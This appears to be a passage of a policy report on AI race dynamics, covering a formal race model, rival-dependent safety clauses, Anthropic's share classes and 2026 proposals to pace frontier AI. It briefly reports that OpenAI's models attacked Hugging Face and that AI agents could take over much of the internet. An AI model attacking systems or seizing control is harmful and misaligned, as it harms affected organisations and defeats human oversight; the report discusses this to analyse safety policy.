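Liability is less effective when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident would cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims would also have to prove which model an attacker had used.

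### A formal model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competitors would give up. Their model, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has four parts:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
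3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The "enmity", e, measures how much it minds losing.

When nobody knows any team's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

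s = μ / (en)

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The next table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping μ at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
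| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these cases, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. But extra teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

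When all the teams in the model know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a higher safety level when its lead is larger. The level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the enmity falls to 0.5, it chooses 0.6.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the race has one winner, only the winner's precautions matter, and teams choose once and cannot make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. AI companies in 2026 compete over many releases, and several can make money at once, so they have less reason to risk everything on one release. But a cyberattack might mostly hurt hospitals or banks, which gives a developer less reason to be careful than a team in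 the race model has. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions but not for forecasting the chance of a real disaster.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading developers take rivals' actions into account in their safety frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it could lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this had happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

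Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if it lacked the required safeguards. The third version, adopted in February 2026, largely limits the promise of delay to cases where Anthropic is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations took similar ones.

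Such clauses make sense if a rival's release means that the company's own release would add little risk. A company that kept its restriction would then prevent little harm and lose customers to a less careful company, which would gain money and influence. Under pressure, a company might also break a promise to hold back regardless of what others do, so it is more honest to publish the exception in advance.

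The main argument against these clauses is that several companies that have them can lower their standards together. Armstrong and his colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this when the rival has good safeguards, but does little when the rival model is one like Kimi K3.1 Pro, because almost any safeguards would be stronger than that model's. The condition about overall risk would then matter most, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

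Developers have sometimes kept their restrictions even when they had grounds to relax them. Anthropic still reserved exploit writing for vetted users when it released Fable 5.2 in November, two months after the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploit tests. OpenAI went further in August when it unilaterally paused some of its frontier training, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Both examples show that a company can bear some loss from restraint, but neither company gave up most of its sales.

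### How much time open-weight rivals leave

A restriction can keep an ability scarce roughly until open-weight models match it. For Mythos's cyber skills, that took about five to seven months, which gave maintainers time to fix the most urgent software flaws but not to clear the backlog. Developing and distributing a vaccine against an engineered disease would usually take far longer, so a restriction on biological abilities would need to last longer to do as much good.

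Slowing down research is harder than delaying a release. A company that only delays a release can keep working on its next model and stay ahead. If the leading companies slow their research while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and halve their speed. After 12 months, they have made six months of progress and the Chinese developers have caught up. The leaders have reached that level six months later than they would have at full speed. A smaller slowdown could last longer, but it would still delay the leaders' progress by only six months before the Chinese developers caught up.

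In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety work "an extra year or two" without giving up America's lead. On these figures, American companies could not gain that much time unless Chinese developers slowed down too. An agreement with China, limits on chip exports or better defences against distillation could achieve this. If Chinese developers slowed to three quarters of their normal speed, they would take 24 months to catch up, and American companies would gain 12 months.

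### Whether Anthropic's investors can demand a release

Shareholders also press a company to release its models, since they lose money when it delays a profitable one. Anthropic designed its share listing to limit their control. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public.

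| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested experts in subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust chooses most of the board, and the founders' single share normally decides the other seats, so public investors cannot vote in directors who would force a release. Selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

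Directors can also resist pressure for profit by citing Anthropic's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh interests besides those of its shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. The same arrangement could protect a decision to withhold a model.

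None of this requires Anthropic to withhold anything. The duty to balance interests does not put safety first. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that duty, so people harmed by a model could not use it to challenge the model's release. The trustees choose directors but have no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

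The prospectus supports both views. Mowshowitz reads it as Anthropic telling investors that it does not fully maximise profits. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns in it that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its ability to measure whether models are aligned may decline. These warnings would make it harder for shareholders to argue later that a costly safety delay had surprised them, but the warnings do not commit Anthropic to such a delay.

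Investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its computing commitments and would reduce the value of its staff's shares. So although the founders have the power to accept a loss for safety, they also have financial reasons not to. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The restriction of Mythos Preview is one plausible example, but a shortage of computers probably made the sacrifice smaller than it looked.

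### Proposals to hold back together

By late 2026, the companies were asking for arrangements that would mean they didn't have to hold back alone. Amodei set out a three-step plan in September. On 9 November, several governments and companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on AI's abilities in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November.

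| Proposal | What companies would do | Effect on the loss from restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, step 1 | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | No direct effect, but rivals could trust that a company is holding back |
| Amodei, step 2 | Follow common standards and speed limits within democratic countries | Mostly ends losses to other companies in those countries |
| Amodei, step 3 | Follow limits agreed with authoritarian governments too | Reduces losses to Chinese rivals, if countries can verify compliance |
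| OpenAI | Stop at each limit until safeguards are adequate | Small if every leading company stops, large if only one does |
| Paris Call | Work towards common evaluation and risk management | Almost none for now |

Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

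Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by November had begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators can examine training as well as finished models, so they could detect a company that delayed a release but continued rapid development internally. Amodei then proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the industry does.

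Competition law is one obstacle to the second step, because regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to delay products as illegal collusion. Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reported the same legal problem when Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down and hoped rivals would follow.

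Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. This objection is strongest against a speed limit, which would preserve the leader's advantage if everyone slowed equally, whereas a fixed limit on ability would stop the leader first and let others catch up.

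OpenAI's proposal is closer to a fixed limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better, and researchers often use its logarithm, called loss.

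Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, while real companies might use such figures to check that others are keeping an agreement.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three problems with using loss as a limit: loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage of training that loss measures.

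In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this gap using open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. If only one company adopted the cap, it would lose less than by stopping altogether, but it would also gain less time for safety work.

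*OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, in The Information, warned that getting every leading developer to agree may be harder than choosing a measure. Even the Paris Call, a much weaker agreement, left out major developers and countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth. It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so a signatory that held back a model could still lose customers to another signatory, as well as to Google.
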